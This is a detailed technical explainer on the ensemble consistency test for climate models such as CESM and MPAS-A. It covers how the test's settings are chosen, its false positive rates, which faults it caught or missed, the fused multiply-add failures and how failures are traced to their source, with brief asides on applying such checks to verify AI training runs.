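The 2024 investigation also reports that ensemble size has a "remarkable and counterintuitive" effect on the test's sensitivity, which Molinari and colleagues trace to the estimated variances. A small ensemble narrows some of the acceptance regions, so the test rejects more changed programs but also more faithful ones. A test can therefore look more sensitive because its ensemble is too small, although one would normally expect more data to increase sensitivity. A sensitivity figure means little unless the false positive rate is reported with it.

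### Choosing the settings for a new model

The original settings were partly ad hoc and specific to CESM, which made it hard for other groups to adopt the test. In 2025 Price-Broncucia and colleagues published a procedure for choosing the settings and applied it to MPAS-A and CESM 2.3.

The tester starts with a large experimental ensemble, with about ten times as many runs as there are output variables. MPAS-A outputs more than 100 variables by default, but many are constant or play no part in the simulation. Excluding those left 43 variables, so the ensemble needed 430 runs. CESM 2.3, with 275 variables, needed 2,750. The factor of ten is a rule of thumb, and a later step shows whether it was enough. The tester doesn't yet know how long the test runs should be, so these runs must be longer than the final test will need, with output saved at several time steps.

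To choose the run length, the tester counts how many variables fail the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a set of values could plausibly have come from a normal distribution (a bell curve). Many variables fail at first, because the perturbation changes only one field, such as temperature, and takes time to reach the rest. In MPAS-A, the air temperature two metres above the ground looked roughly normal sooner than accumulated snow did. As the perturbation spreads, the count drops and then levels off above zero, because 5% of normal variables would fail by chance at the usual threshold. The tester sets the run length at about the point where the count levels off.

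The count leveled off after 12 steps, or 2.4 simulated hours, for MPAS-A. CESM 2.3 took seven steps, close to the nine that Milroy and colleagues had chosen by looking at how far runs spread apart. The CESM data were noisier, and choosing seven also depended on knowing that the program calculates some variables only on odd-numbered steps. If the count never levels off, the perturbation may not be reaching the whole model, and the tester should be wary of using the method.

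Next, the tester removes variables that would break the calculation: constants, whole-number outputs and exact linear combinations of other variables. Strongly correlated variables can stay. MPAS-A had 13 pairs with correlations above 0.75, so Price-Broncucia and colleagues checked whether these caused extra false alarms. They repeatedly built ensembles of 200 runs from the 430, tested runs they had left out, and traced each failed component back to its variables. All the variables contributed about equally to the failures, including the correlated ones and those that had failed the normality test.

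The tester keeps enough components to explain 95% of the ensemble's variance. Because of the estimation bias, a small ensemble exaggerates the largest components, so it takes fewer of them to reach 95%, and the tester discards components that the test needs. To avoid this, the tester recalculates the number with larger and larger ensembles until it stops rising. It settled at 26 components for MPAS-A once the ensemble had 200 runs, and at 130 for CESM 2.3 with about 1,450 runs.

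These numbers give a minimum ensemble size, but more runs may be needed to make the false positive rate low enough. The tester first uses the formula to set the limit, then measures the actual rate by resampling the experimental runs, much as Milroy and colleagues did, with 10,000 trials for each ensemble size. MPAS-A's rate was below 0.5% with 200 runs, so its ensemble did not have to grow, while CESM 2.3 needed 1,800 runs.

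| | CESM in 2018 | MPAS-A | CESM 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output variables | 108 | 43 | 275 |
| Time steps | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| Components | 50 | 26 | 130 |
| Limit (standard deviations) | 2 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Rate from the formula | 0.35% | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| Runs in the reference ensemble | 350 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Runs per output variable | 3.2 | 4.7 | 6.5 |

There is no fixed ratio of runs to variables to copy for a new program, but the settings for one program seem reasonably stable. *Methods and Tools for the Application of the UF-ECT*, an earlier set of workshop slides by Price-Broncucia, Baker and Hammerling, reports 128 components, a limit of 2.23 and 1,650 runs for the new CESM atmosphere. When Price-Broncucia and colleagues repeated the procedure on a grid with half the spacing, they needed 133 components instead of 130 to capture 95% of the variance, and the false positive rate with 1,800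 runs was about 0.6%. They judged this close enough to use the same settings for both grids.

### Measuring the rate on actual ports

Resampling measures how often the test fails runs from the accepted configuration, with the same machine and compiler. A port changes the rounding throughout the program, so a sound port may fail more often. Measuring its failure rate requires many runs of the port.

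The tester can then calculate the port's exhaustive failure rate, which is the share of all possible three-run tests that fail. With 30 runs there are 4,060 such tests, and the rate estimates how likely a user with three runs is to see a failure. This is most useful for borderline changes. If 40% of the tests fail, one user will probably pass the port, but another with equally good runs may well reject it, and neither could tell from a single verdict that the port was borderline.

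The 4,060 tests overlap heavily, however. Each run belongs to 406 of them, and only ten sets can be formed without reusing a run. If two of the 30 runs fail the same three components, all 28 sets that contain both runs will fail, which alone puts the rate at 0.7%. Small differences between exhaustive failure rates therefore mean little. Milroy and colleagues sensibly classed changes with rates of 0.7% and 2.1% as passes, even though both were above the 0.5% target. They also saw a rate of 92%, which is too high to put down to overlap.

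Price-Broncucia and colleagues measured the false positive rate for five changes to MPAS-A that should have been harmless: another compiler, a lower optimisation level, more processor cores, a mathematically equivalent reordering of some calculations, and a new supercomputer with FMA switched off. The rates ranged from 0.10% to 0.44%, all below the target, which is good evidence that the false positive rate carries over to ordinary ports of this model. However, they are two to nine times the 0.05% that the formula gives for 26 components. For CESM 2.3, resampling gave about 0.5%, compared with 0.19% from the formula. When adapting the test to another program, it is probably best to use the formula to choose starting values and resampling to estimate the actual rate.

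With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per test, a verifier who tested 100 segments of an honest trainer's run would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, if the results were independent. The natural response to a failure is to make three fresh runs and test again, since two chance failures in a row would be very rare. Retesting helps if the first three runs were unlucky, but much less if some of the variances estimated from the reference ensemble are too low, because the second test uses the same acceptance regions.

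## Which errors has the test caught, and which has it missed?

Sensitivity is harder to measure than the false positive rate, because it depends on the fault, and nobody has a representative sample of the faults that occur in climate models. The test's developers have deliberately altered models and counted how many failed the test. They have also described some real faults found with the test during CESM's development.

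### Eleven altered settings

Baker and colleagues asked climate scientists which settings of the atmosphere model ought to have a non-trivial effect on the climate. They changed eleven of these one at a time, using values intended for other configurations of the model, such as higher-resolution ones, and applied the one-year test to each change.

| Altered setting | Default | New value | Change | Components out of range in at least two runs |
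|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust emissions | 0.55 | 0.45 | −18% | 9 |
| Entrainment in shallow convection | 5 | 10 | +100% | 24 |
| Cloud fraction in deep convection | 0.10 | 0.14 | +40% | 27 |
| Minimum humidity for high clouds | 0.8 | 0.9 | +13% | 30 |
| Conversion of cloud water to rain over land | 0.0059 | 0.0035 | −41% | 33 |
| Diffusion of layer thickness (NU-P) | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ | −90% | 35 |
| Removal of aerosols by rain (FACTB) | 0.1 | 1.0 | +900% | 36 |
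| Removal of aerosols by rain (FACTIC) | 0.4 | 1.0 | +150% | 43 |
| Minimum humidity for low clouds | 0.8975 | 0.85 | −5% | 44 |
| Conversion of cloud water to rain over ocean | 0.045 | 0.0035 | −92% | 45 |
| Horizontal diffusion (NU) | 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10¹⁴ | −10% | 1 |

Ten of the eleven changes failed because they disturbed more than the limit of three components, most by a wide margin. Five changes that should have been harmless, such as using another compiler, disturbed two components at most. The size of a change doesn't reliably predict how many components it disturbs. A 5% cut in the humidity threshold for low clouds disturbed 44 of the 50, probably because low clouds affect radiation, temperature and rain over much of the globe.

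The result of ten out of eleven doesn't estimate the test's sensitivity to bugs in general, because the scientists picked settings they expected to matter, and five of the settings changed by a factor of two or more.

Baker and colleagues had expected the change in NU to fail too, but it passed. NU controls the horizontal diffusion that smooths out the smallest-scale variations in the model's fields. They explain that weakening this diffusion changes small-scale features and extremes, such as the heaviest rainfall, but not the mean of the smoothed field. They think the change probably did affect some aspects of the climate in ways that annual global means could not reveal.

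The pass was also partly luck. When Milroy and colleagues made 30 one-year runs with the altered NU and compared them with a newer reference ensemble, the exhaustive failure rate was 33%. A user with three runs would therefore have seen a pass about two-thirds of the time. The ultra-fast test had a failure rate of 100% for NU and for each of the other ten settings.

### Faults found during development

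CESM's developers run the test on every supported machine before they issue a beta version whose output differs from the previous one. A failure delays the release while they look for the cause.

One of these failures came early, when Baker and colleagues were still judging runs by root-mean-square Z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a run's values typically lie from the ensemble's average. A beta version of CESM 1.2 passed on every machine except Mira, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, where it failed decisively. An extensive investigation found an error in the atmosphere's energy balance and traced it to the code that generates random cloud patterns. The error only appeared on big-endian machines, which store the bytes of a number in the opposite order to most computers, and Mira was the only one in the group. This is good evidence for comparing new runs with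 an ensemble, but it doesn't show that the later rule of counting failed components works.

The current rule detected faults in a new sea-ice model. When developers replaced version 4 of the ice code, CICE, with version 5, the test failed on every supported machine, although the change was not supposed to affect the climate. On Yellowstone, the new code put 19, 20 and 19 components out of range with three different compilers, compared with 1, 0 and 0 for the old code. The developers then found several errors, along with settings that needed retuning, in CICE5's "prescribed" mode, in which a data file fixes where the ice is and the code calculates only the thermodynamics. They had not noticed the errors when they tested CICE5 by itself before adding it to CESM. The ensemble test revealed them even though it uses only the atmosphere's output.

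*Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a similar gap in component tests. It reports converting NICAM, a Japanese global atmosphere model, from Fortran to C++. Unit tests gave each new routine the same inputs as the old one and compared the outputs. The physics routines passed, but an ordinary run of the whole model then showed a systematic discrepancy in the longwave radiation reaching the ground. The developers used an ensemble only to assess the finished port, and compared individual quantities over 10-day simulations without using principal components.

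Price-Broncucia and colleagues say that the ultra-fast test recently caught errors developers had introduced while rewriting parts of CESM for GPUs, but give no details.

When the test fails, someone still has to find the cause. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) describes an investigation into why CESM's output differed between two supercomputers. The investigation relied equally on data analysis, climate science, experience with the code and intuition.

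We can't learn from these cases how often the test misses a real fault, because nobody records a fault that goes unnoticed. Most of what we know about the test's misses therefore comes from changes people made deliberately.

### When a few hours and a year disagree

Milroy and colleagues found that the ultra-fast and one-year tests usually agree. For example, the climate model failed both when the team started the land model from a cold state, cut its carbon dioxide concentration from 367 to 280 parts per million, or switched on its carbon and nitrogen cycle. It passed both when the team turned off heating and air conditioning in cities, which cover less than 1% of the land. The team expected that pass because the change has a tiny effect on the climate. But turning them off still altered the computation, so someone checking whether a program had been changed would count the pass as a miss.

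The two tests disagreed about seven changes. The percentages here are exhaustive failure rates from 30 runs.

| Change | One-year test | Ultra-fast test |
|---|---|---|
| Different random number generator in the radiation code (RAND-MT) | 4.7% | 99.4% |
| Different time-stepping method (TSTEP_TYPE) | 2.5% | 100% |
| Less frequent transport of tracers (QSPLIT) | 1.8% | 100% |
| No reflected sunlight north of 57°N (CPL_BUG) | 41.6% | 0.1% |
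| Much faster drainage of soil water (CLM_HYDRO_BASEFLOW) | 30.7% | 0.1% |
| Weaker horizontal diffusion (NU) | 33.0% | 100% |
| Glacier ice that reflects no sunlight (CLM_ALBICE_00) | 12.8% | 96.3% |

The radiation code uses random numbers to calculate cloud properties, and after nine time steps the cloud statistics still depend on which random number generator was used. Milroy and colleagues did not expect or want the choice of generator to matter over a year. They took the 4.7% failure rate as confirmation that it doesn't, although that is about nine times the test's target rate for false positives.

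TSTEP_TYPE and QSPLIT alter how the model advances the atmosphere in time. With QSPLIT, the model moves tracers (substances carried by the wind) once every nine short internal steps instead of at every step. According to Milroy and colleagues, errors of this kind affect small, fast waves but not the large-scale patterns that determine the climate. They call the ultra-fast test's failures potentially misleading, but the failures are correct if the test is used to check whether the computation changed.

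Time-stepping errors can also be harmful. A wiki page of ACME, a US Department of Energy climate modelling project, describes a bug in a high-resolution version of CESM that divided the atmosphere's time steps incorrectly. The simulated energetics and variability, including wave activity, were wrong, and people noticed only when they analysed the finished output. Most automated checks at the time covered only the averaged climate. The page doesn't mention an ensemble test. Judging by QSPLIT, a related change, the ultra-fast version of the test might well have detected the bug and the one-year version might not have, but this is a guess.

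Milroy and colleagues also looked for changes that would pass after nine steps but fail after a year. None of the changes that climate scientists and software engineers suggested behaved this way, so the team designed two that would. CPL_BUG makes the surface north of 57°N absorb all the sunlight that reaches it. The runs begin on 1 January, when that region gets almost no sun in the first five hours, but in summer it has nearly constant daylight. CLM_HYDRO_BASEFLOW multiplies a drainage coefficient by 10,000. After a few hours this has changed only the deep soil, and the effect takes months to reach the air.

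With three runs, both changes would still probably pass the one-year test. Milroy and colleagues suggest that the annual average dilutes slow effects because it includes the early part of the year, before those effects appear. Such cases were hard to find by accident, which is reassuring, but people who knew the model well and set out to evade the ultra-fast test succeeded.

The researchers set the reflectivity of bare glacier ice to zero, which affected only 0.36% of the grid cells. They expected the altered runs to pass both tests, but the runs failed the ultra-fast one. To find out why, they compared the altered runs with the ensemble on all 108 variables and found four that behaved very differently. All four measure sunlight under clear skies. The accepted runs barely differ on these variables, because incoming sunlight is practically the same in every run at a given moment and clear-sky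 values leave out the effect of clouds. Even a little extra absorption was therefore noticeable, and on three of the four variables the altered runs did not overlap with the ensemble at all. Over a year, feedbacks spread the effect unevenly around the globe, and the distributions became much harder to tell apart.

The changes to glaciers and cities both affected small areas, but only the glacier change was detectable. Whether a change is detectable depends on how large a shift it causes compared with the spread of the affected quantity across faithful runs, so even a change to a small area can be detectable if that spread is small.

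### How small a change can the test detect?

Price-Broncucia and colleagues changed four settings of MPAS-A's numerical methods by 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, both up and down, which gives a better idea of where detection begins. At 10%, all eight changes had an exhaustive failure rate of 100%. For three of the settings, reliable detection began between 1% and 10%.

The fourth setting is the height at which the model starts to damp vertical motion, 22 kilometres by default. The test was sensitive to a change of 0.1%, or 22 metres, although the model's layers are roughly 550 metres thick on average. So no single percentage threshold for detection applies to every setting, even within one model.

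They also wanted to test all of MPAS-A in single precision, with 32-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones. Developers of both MPAS-A and CESM expected this to fail. The team could not make independent test runs, because the perturbations that distinguish one run from another are near the last digit of a 64-bit temperature and vanish when the program stores fewer digits. How to test a program that uses lower precision than its reference ensemble remains an open question. Milroy and colleagues had earlier switched a single CESM function, which calculates the saturation pressure of water vapour, to single precision, and none of the 4,060 ultra-fast tests failed.

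### An off-by-one error

The developers of MPAS-A also deliberately introduced a realistic programming mistake. Near the top of the atmosphere, the model sets a minimum for eddy viscosity, a measure of how strongly turbulence smooths the flow. The minimum is a constant $\mu$ in the top layer, $\tfrac{2}{3}\mu$ in the next layer down, and $\tfrac{1}{3}\mu$ in the one below that. The original code had one line for each layer.

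Suppose a programmer wants to let users choose how many layers have a minimum. With $N$ layers in the model and $F$ of them receiving a minimum, the correct general formula for layer $i$ is

$$K_{\min}(i) = \left(1 - \frac{N-i}{F}\right)\mu.$$

For $F = 3$ this gives the original values. The faulty version has $N - i + 1$ in place of $N - i$, an off-by-one error. The minimums become $\tfrac{2}{3}\mu$, $\tfrac{1}{3}\mu$ and 0, so every layer gets the value meant for the layer below.

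The correct rewrite is mathematically identical to the original, but its output did not match bit for bit, even with compiler optimisation off. A developer would therefore see different numbers whether or not the rewrite contained the mistake. Price-Broncucia and colleagues compared the correct and mistaken rewrites with the original after 30 time steps, or six simulated hours, and separately ran the ultra-fast test.

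| Comparison with the original code | Correct rewrite | Faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square difference, horizontal wind (m/s) | 0.12430 | 0.12436 |
| Root-mean-square difference, vertical wind (m/s) | 0.00620 | 0.00630 |
| Largest difference at any point, horizontal wind (m/s) | 8.37 | 10.84 |
| Largest difference at any point, vertical wind (m/s) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Exhaustive failure rate, ultra-fast test | 0.22% | 100% |

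The root-mean-square differences are almost the same. The largest differences are somewhat bigger for the faulty version, but a developer with only one of these columns couldn't tell whether its values were normal.

### Why a distance misses what the test detects

A root-mean-square difference combines the effect of the bug with the chaotic divergence between runs, and chaos can easily contribute most of the total. Suppose that each grid point's value varies randomly between faithful runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently of the other points, and that a bug adds $\delta$ everywhere. The expected mean squared difference between a faithful run and a faulty one is then

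$$2\sigma^2 + \delta^2.$$

With 10,000 grid points, $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, two faithful runs have a root-mean-square difference of about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$. If one run has the bug, the difference rises to about $\sqrt{2.01} \approx 1.418$, an increase of 0.25%. The difference between faithful runs varies by about 0.7% from pair to pair, so the bug would be hard to spot even if the tester knew the normal range.

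When each run is averaged over the whole grid, the random variations mostly cancel, because they are positive at some points and negative at others. The average then varies between faithful runs with a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The bug shifts every point in the same direction, so it still moves the average by the full 0.1, which is ten standard deviations. In a real atmosphere neighbouring points are correlated, so less of the noise cancels, but averaging still helps for the same reason. The ensemble provides the standard deviation needed to recognise the shift.

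Timing may explain part of the contrast in the off-by-one experiment. Price-Broncucia and colleagues set the ultra-fast test for MPAS-A to run after 12 steps, but they measured the distances after 30, when chaos had had longer to obscure the bug's effect. Distances measured at step 12 might have separated the two versions better.

Averaging loses its advantage if a bug leaves the global mean unchanged, as can happen in the ocean model. A test of global means would miss such a bug, but a root-mean-square comparison would detect it if the changes were large enough, because squaring the differences stops positive and negative ones from cancelling.

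## Why do some sound machines fail the test?

The runs in a reference ensemble start from slightly different temperatures but use the same compiled program on the same machine. A port instead changes the rounding at every step. The ensemble consistency test is fair to a sound port only if both kinds of disturbance lead to the same distribution of outputs. They usually do, but when they don't, a sound machine can fail.

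### Three narrow failures

Baker and colleagues applied the one-year test to nine other configurations that CESM supported and expected all of them to pass, but three failed.

| Machine | System | Compiler | Components out of range in at least two runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Cray XE6 | PGI | 1 | Pass |
| Blue Waters | Cray XE6 | PGI | 5 | Fail |
| Edison | Cray XC30 | Intel | 1 | Pass |
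| Eos | Cray XC30 | Intel | 4 | Fail |
| Mira | IBM Blue Gene/Q | IBM | 5 | Fail |
| Titan | AMD Opteron | PGI | 0 | Pass |
| Janus | Intel Westmere | Intel | 1 | Pass |
| Goldbach | Intel Xeon | Intel | 0 | Pass |
| Goldbach | Intel Xeon | PGI | 0 | Pass |

These failures were narrow, since a port fails at three components and the altered model settings that failed had disturbed between 9 and 45. But bad luck is a poor explanation. If each port had a 0.5% chance of failing, three or more failures out of nine would happen about once in 100,000 such surveys. The type of machine doesn't explain the failures either. Hopper and Blue Waters were the same Cray model with the same make of compiler, as were Edison and Eos, yet one of each pair passed and the other failed. (Their processors or compiler versions may still have differed.)

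Baker and colleagues then made seven more sets of three runs on each of the two machines, Mira and Blue Waters. They also built three more reference ensembles on Yellowstone, one with the PGI compiler, one with GNU and one with Intel's compiler with optimisation switched off. Including the originals, they had eight sets of runs per machine to test against four ensembles, which gave 32 verdicts for each machine. The choice of ensemble changed how many components failed in a given set, but with every ensemble some sets passed and others failed. Baker and colleagues concluded that these were borderline cases, in which it is hard to tell a bug from natural variability.

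The ensemble's size may have contributed to the failures. It had 151 runs for 120 variables, and small ensembles make some acceptance regions too narrow. But this would have affected every port, and the six that passed had at most one component out of range.

A decisive failure can be hard to interpret too. On Yellowstone itself, Baker and colleagues tried a more aggressive optimisation level with three versions of the Intel compiler. Versions 13 and 14 put one component out of range, while version 15 put 38 out of range, though it had passed at the ordinary level. They suspected a fault in the compiler, but tracing it through such a large program would have taken a long time, so they thought it more productive to avoid that compiler. That is a reasonable choice for a climate centre, but it doesn't show that the compiler was at fault.

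### Pooling runs from several compilers

One response is to put more kinds of variation into the ensemble. In *Towards characterizing the variability of statistically consistent Community Earth System Model simulations*, Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2016) examined variation from compilers and small code changes, as well as from perturbed temperatures. They recommended an ensemble of either 300 or 453 runs, split equally among the Intel, GNU and PGI compilers. Two years later, Milroy and colleagues wrote that pooling compilers in this way had made the test more accurate.

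If two compilers produce slightly different averages on some component, the pooled standard deviation includes that difference as well as the spread within each compiler's runs. The acceptance region therefore widens on components where the compilers disagree and stays about the same on the others. This is better than raising the limit from two standard deviations to three, which would widen the region on every component.

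However, a pooled ensemble of 453 runs is also three times the size of the original, and a larger ensemble has fewer false positives even if all its runs come from one compiler. Results from the ultra-fast test suggest that size could account for much of the benefit. Its 350 runs differed only in their perturbations, yet ports to the GNU and PGI compilers had exhaustive failure rates of 0.0% and 0.1%. Milroy and colleagues also tried five small code changes from the 2016 study, such as replacing a division with multiplication by the reciprocal or unpacking data from other processors in a different order, and none had a failure rate above 0.7%. The comparison is imperfect because the ultra-fast test measures the model after nine steps rather than over a year, but compiler variety doesn't seem necessary, at least at nine steps.

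A full ensemble for each configuration helps show how configurations differ. Robinson (2019), in workshop slides about the atmosphere model AM4 from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, asked whether the spread due to rounding depends on the platform. He listed 300 one-year runs with the production configuration, 100 with a processor option called AVX, 100 with a newer Intel compiler and 95 with Cray's compiler, as well as runs on another machine, Theta. Each run began with a change of 10⁻¹³ K at a single random point. With this many runs per configuration, a modeller can see whether a new compiler shifts the average, changes the spread or alters the relationships between variables, but a pass-or-fail result from three runs can't distinguish these effects.

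### The trouble with fused multiply-add

The most persistent problem, which pooling compilers did not solve, comes from fused multiply-add (FMA), an instruction that rounds once where a separate multiply and add round twice. In 2016 Milroy and colleagues traced Mira's failures to FMA. The machine's output was statistically distinguishable from the ensemble's when FMA was enabled, but it passed once FMA was disabled.

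The same thing then happened on newer machines. The percentages below are exhaustive failure rates on the ultra-fast test, from 30 runs each.

| Model and machine | With FMA | Without FMA |
|---|---|---|
| CESM on Cheyenne | 92.2% | 2.1% |
| CESM on Summit, at the University of Colorado | 77.2% | 0.0% |
| MPAS-A on Derecho | 88.37% | 0.10% |

On Cheyenne, Milroy and colleagues switched on and off a set of optimisations named after AVX2, an extension of the processor's instruction set. The set activates FMA along with other things, so the Cheyenne result alone doesn't isolate the effect of FMA. The Summit result does, because there they switched FMA itself. On Derecho, Price-Broncucia and colleagues found the problem in MPAS-A too, so it isn't confined to CESM. They compare the effect of FMA on MPAS-A with that of changing one of the model's scientific settings by 1% to 10%.

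Cheyenne and Summit also failed the one-year test when they used FMA, so the effect doesn't disappear after the first few hours. For that test, Milroy and colleagues used a pooled ensemble of 300 runs from three compilers. Pooling didn't help because the runs came from Yellowstone, whose processors had no FMA instruction, so the ensemble didn't include the variation that FMA causes.

Price-Broncucia and colleagues note that FMA should in theory give more accurate results, because it rounds less often. The test can therefore reject a machine whose arithmetic is better than the reference machine's. In *The Fused Multiply-Add and Global Atmospheric Models*, Price-Broncucia, Baker and Duda (2024) investigated why FMA fails when other changes that should be equally harmless pass. FMA alters rounding throughout the program, but that doesn't fully explain the failures, because changing the compiler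 or turning off optimisation can do the same and still pass. Price-Broncucia and colleagues still describe the exact mechanism as unclear.

One possible reason is that FMA introduces a bias. It can change the result of a particular formula in the same direction again and again. Reordering a sum also changes its rounding error, but the change is often about as likely to be up as down, and small random disturbances like these resemble a perturbed start.

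A toy example shows how. A machine that keeps three significant digits runs a program that calculates a × a − b × b and forms a cloud if the result is greater than zero. At many grid points, a and b are equal. If both are 1.23, each square is 1.5129, which rounds to 1.51, so the difference is 0 and no cloud forms. With FMA, the machine rounds b × b to 1.51 but subtracts it from the unrounded a × a, which gives 0.0029, so a cloud forms. If both are 1.24, each square is 1.5376, which rounds up to 1.54, so FMA gives −0.0024 and there is still no cloud. Where a and b are equal, FMA therefore adds clouds at some points and never removes any.

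Perturbing the starting values doesn't reproduce this. Without FMA, the result is exactly zero whenever a and b are equal, whatever their value, so the reference ensemble never contains the extra clouds. The example also shows that FMA can make a formula less accurate, since the right answer was 0. Nobody has shown that this mechanism causes the failures in CESM or MPAS-A, but both models contain the kind of thresholds that could turn a tiny bias into a visible one.

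### When the perturbation is too small to store

Climate modellers would like to use single precision because it is faster. The usual perturbations are too small for it, so Price-Broncucia and colleagues could not test MPAS-A in single precision.

Near 250 K, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ K apart. A perturbation of 10⁻¹³ K moves a temperature by three or four of these steps, which is enough to change how the simulated weather develops. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers at the same temperature are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ K apart, roughly 150 million times the size of the perturbation, so the perturbed temperature rounds back to its original value. If the machine also performs its operations in the same order each time, every run is identical.

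Three identical runs provide no more information than one. With a single run and 50 components, the usual rule would reject about 40% of faithful ports.

If a tester used a larger perturbation, say 10⁻⁴ K, for the single-precision runs alone, a failure could be due to the perturbation rather than the precision. Those runs would begin a billion times further apart than the reference runs did, and would probably have spread much more by step nine.

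Rebuilding the reference ensemble with the larger perturbation would make the starting conditions match, but the accepted runs would be further apart at step nine, so the test would miss more small faults. Single-precision arithmetic would still produce much larger rounding errors at every later step, and the tester would have to decide whether that extra noise is acceptable.

Milroy and colleagues' single-precision trial of one CESM function avoided these difficulties because the temperature field stayed in double precision, which preserved the perturbations. The trial's pass is therefore weak evidence that a whole model in single precision would also pass.

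### Tracing a failure to its source

*Finding the Root Causes of Statistical Inconsistency in Community Earth System Model Output* points out that a developer has to search millions of lines of code to find out why a sound machine fails. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* describes a way to narrow the search.

The developer first has to find which outputs changed. Each principal component mixes all the variables, so the failed components don't identify these outputs directly. The developer therefore makes a few dozen short runs of the failing version and fits a logistic regression, a formula that estimates from a run's outputs how likely the run is to have come from the failing version rather than the accepted one. A penalty on complicated formulas removes most variables and leaves the few that best distinguish the two versions.

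The next step is to trace those outputs back through the source code. Software converts the code into a directed graph, in which each point is an internal variable and each arrow leads from one variable to another calculated from it. Following the arrows backwards from the affected outputs identifies every variable that could have influenced them, and the developer can discard the rest.

In a climate model, the remaining graph is still too large to inspect by hand. An algorithm divides it into communities, groups of variables with many connections to one another, and ranks the variables in each by centrality, a measure of how important their position in the graph is. The developer runs both versions of the model and compares the values of a few highly ranked variables. If the values differ, the developer next checks the variables that feed into them, and if they agree, the developer can usually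 rule out that part of the graph and look elsewhere. Each round shrinks the graph, until there are few enough suspect lines of code for someone to read.

For example, if a wrong coefficient changes the amount of cloud, the regression might pick out variables for sunlight and rainfall. The backward search from both would lead to the cloud calculation, and comparing internal values there would show where the two versions first differ.

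Tracing a failure to its source works best when the bug is in one place. With FMA, the developer can find the parts of the model that are sensitive to the instruction, but each line of code may be correct, and the shift in the output may come from many lines together. Finding a sensitive calculation also doesn't show which machine's answer is better. Price-Broncucia and colleagues say that RUANDA, a tool for such tracing, has made significant progress but needs more work before developers can use it easily.

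Tracing also requires access to the source code and the ability to run both versions. A climate modeller normally has both, while someone checking an AI company's training run may have neither.

### Who decides what counts as normal variation?

Baker and colleagues say the choice of which ensemble to call "accepted" is critical to their method, and that verification always involves some subjectivity. The software engineers who build CESM's ensembles make this choice, but another group could choose differently. Price-Broncucia and colleagues say developers can adopt a new supercomputer as the reference without working out the test's settings again. If the new reference used FMA, machines without it would probably start to fail.

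The choice also affects the false positive rate. In 2015 the developers hoped that every supported machine would pass. By 2018, Milroy and colleagues listed machines with FMA enabled among the changes they expected to fail, and Price-Broncucia and colleagues later did the same for Derecho. Under that classification, a failure caused by FMA counts as a correct detection rather than a false positive. The five harmless changes to MPAS-A have an average failure rate of about 0.24%. If Derecho with FMA counted as a sixth harmless change, the average would be about 15%. The 0.5% target therefore applies only to the kinds of variation that the developers have agreed to accept.

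They could agree to accept FMA as well, by adding FMA runs to the ensemble. But the extra spread could hide bugs. How much sensitivity the test loses depends on how far apart the configurations are and on which way a bug moves the results.

Take a component on which two sound configurations, A and B, each have a standard deviation of 1, but averages 3 apart. Compared with an ensemble from A alone, a faithful run from B falls outside the acceptance region 84% of the time. If the ensemble contains equal numbers of runs from both, its average lies midway between them and its standard deviation is

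$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 1.80.$$

The limits are now about 3.6 on either side of the midpoint, and a faithful run from either configuration falls outside them only 1.8% of the time.

Now suppose A has a bug that shifts this component by 3. With an ensemble from A alone, 84% of runs with the bug fall outside the limits. With the pooled ensemble, 81% still do if the bug shifts the results away from B. If it shifts them towards B, only 1.8% fall outside, because they land exactly where B's faithful runs do. The test can then no longer distinguish the bug from a legitimate change of machine on this component.

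A tester who knows which configuration produced the new runs can avoid much of this loss by keeping separate ensembles for A and B. Runs from A then have to match A's ensemble, and resembling B on some component doesn't count in their favor. This requires another few hundred short runs for each configuration, which is practical for the ultra-fast test. The tester also needs reliable information about the machine, the compiler and the settings.

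A climate centre can avoid the question by switching FMA off and accepting slower runs. Someone checking a finished AI training run can't change the arithmetic that produced it, so they would need reference runs from the trainer's configuration or from one that behaves the same way. They would first have to check that the configuration is sound.

Mira's history shows why that last step matters. Before anyone found its problem with FMA, Mira had revealed the byte-order error in CESM's cloud code, because its results disagreed with an ensemble from another machine. If developers had built a separate reference ensemble on Mira to accommodate its differences, the test would have accepted the faulty clouds as correct.

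## What other tests do weather and climate modellers use?

The ensemble consistency test averages each output over the globe and compares a few new runs with hundreds of accepted ones. Other groups have built tests that use much shorter runs, or that compare two versions of a model at each grid point. Some developers avoid statistics by making both versions produce identical output.

### Why the perturbation growth test stopped working

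Rosinski and Williamson's 1997 test checks whether a port drifts from the original program faster than a slightly perturbed run of the original does. *A new and inexpensive non-bit-for-bit solution reproducibility test* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) splits this into two conditions. In the first few time steps, the port may differ from the original by at most 10 to 100 times machine rounding. Over the first few days, this difference may not grow faster than the perturbation does.

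Both conditions assume that when the original program runs on the trusted machine, a rounding-sized perturbation stays within 10 to 100 times machine rounding for the first few steps. Wan and colleagues call this condition 0. If it doesn't hold, every port will fail the first condition, even a sound one. The second condition becomes too easy to meet, because the accepted runs diverge so fast that even a faulty port can diverge no faster than they do.

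CAM4, the atmosphere model that preceded CAM5, already violated condition 0 in its normal form. Two accepted runs would differ by about 0.1 K within a few steps. Developers kept using the test by simulating an all-ocean planet, with a few especially sensitive pieces of code switched off or rewritten. The test therefore no longer checked the land model or the original versions of those pieces. With CAM5, differences grew too fast even on the ocean planet.

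The rapid growth of perturbations in CAM5 comes from the parameterizations of clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes. When the model solves only the equations for large-scale air motion, a perturbation produces a temperature difference of only about 10⁻¹² K after two days. Wan and colleagues trace the rapid growth partly to the half-hour time step, which is long for many of the small-scale processes. Each step changes the simulated atmosphere a great deal, so slightly different starting states produce noticeably different changes.

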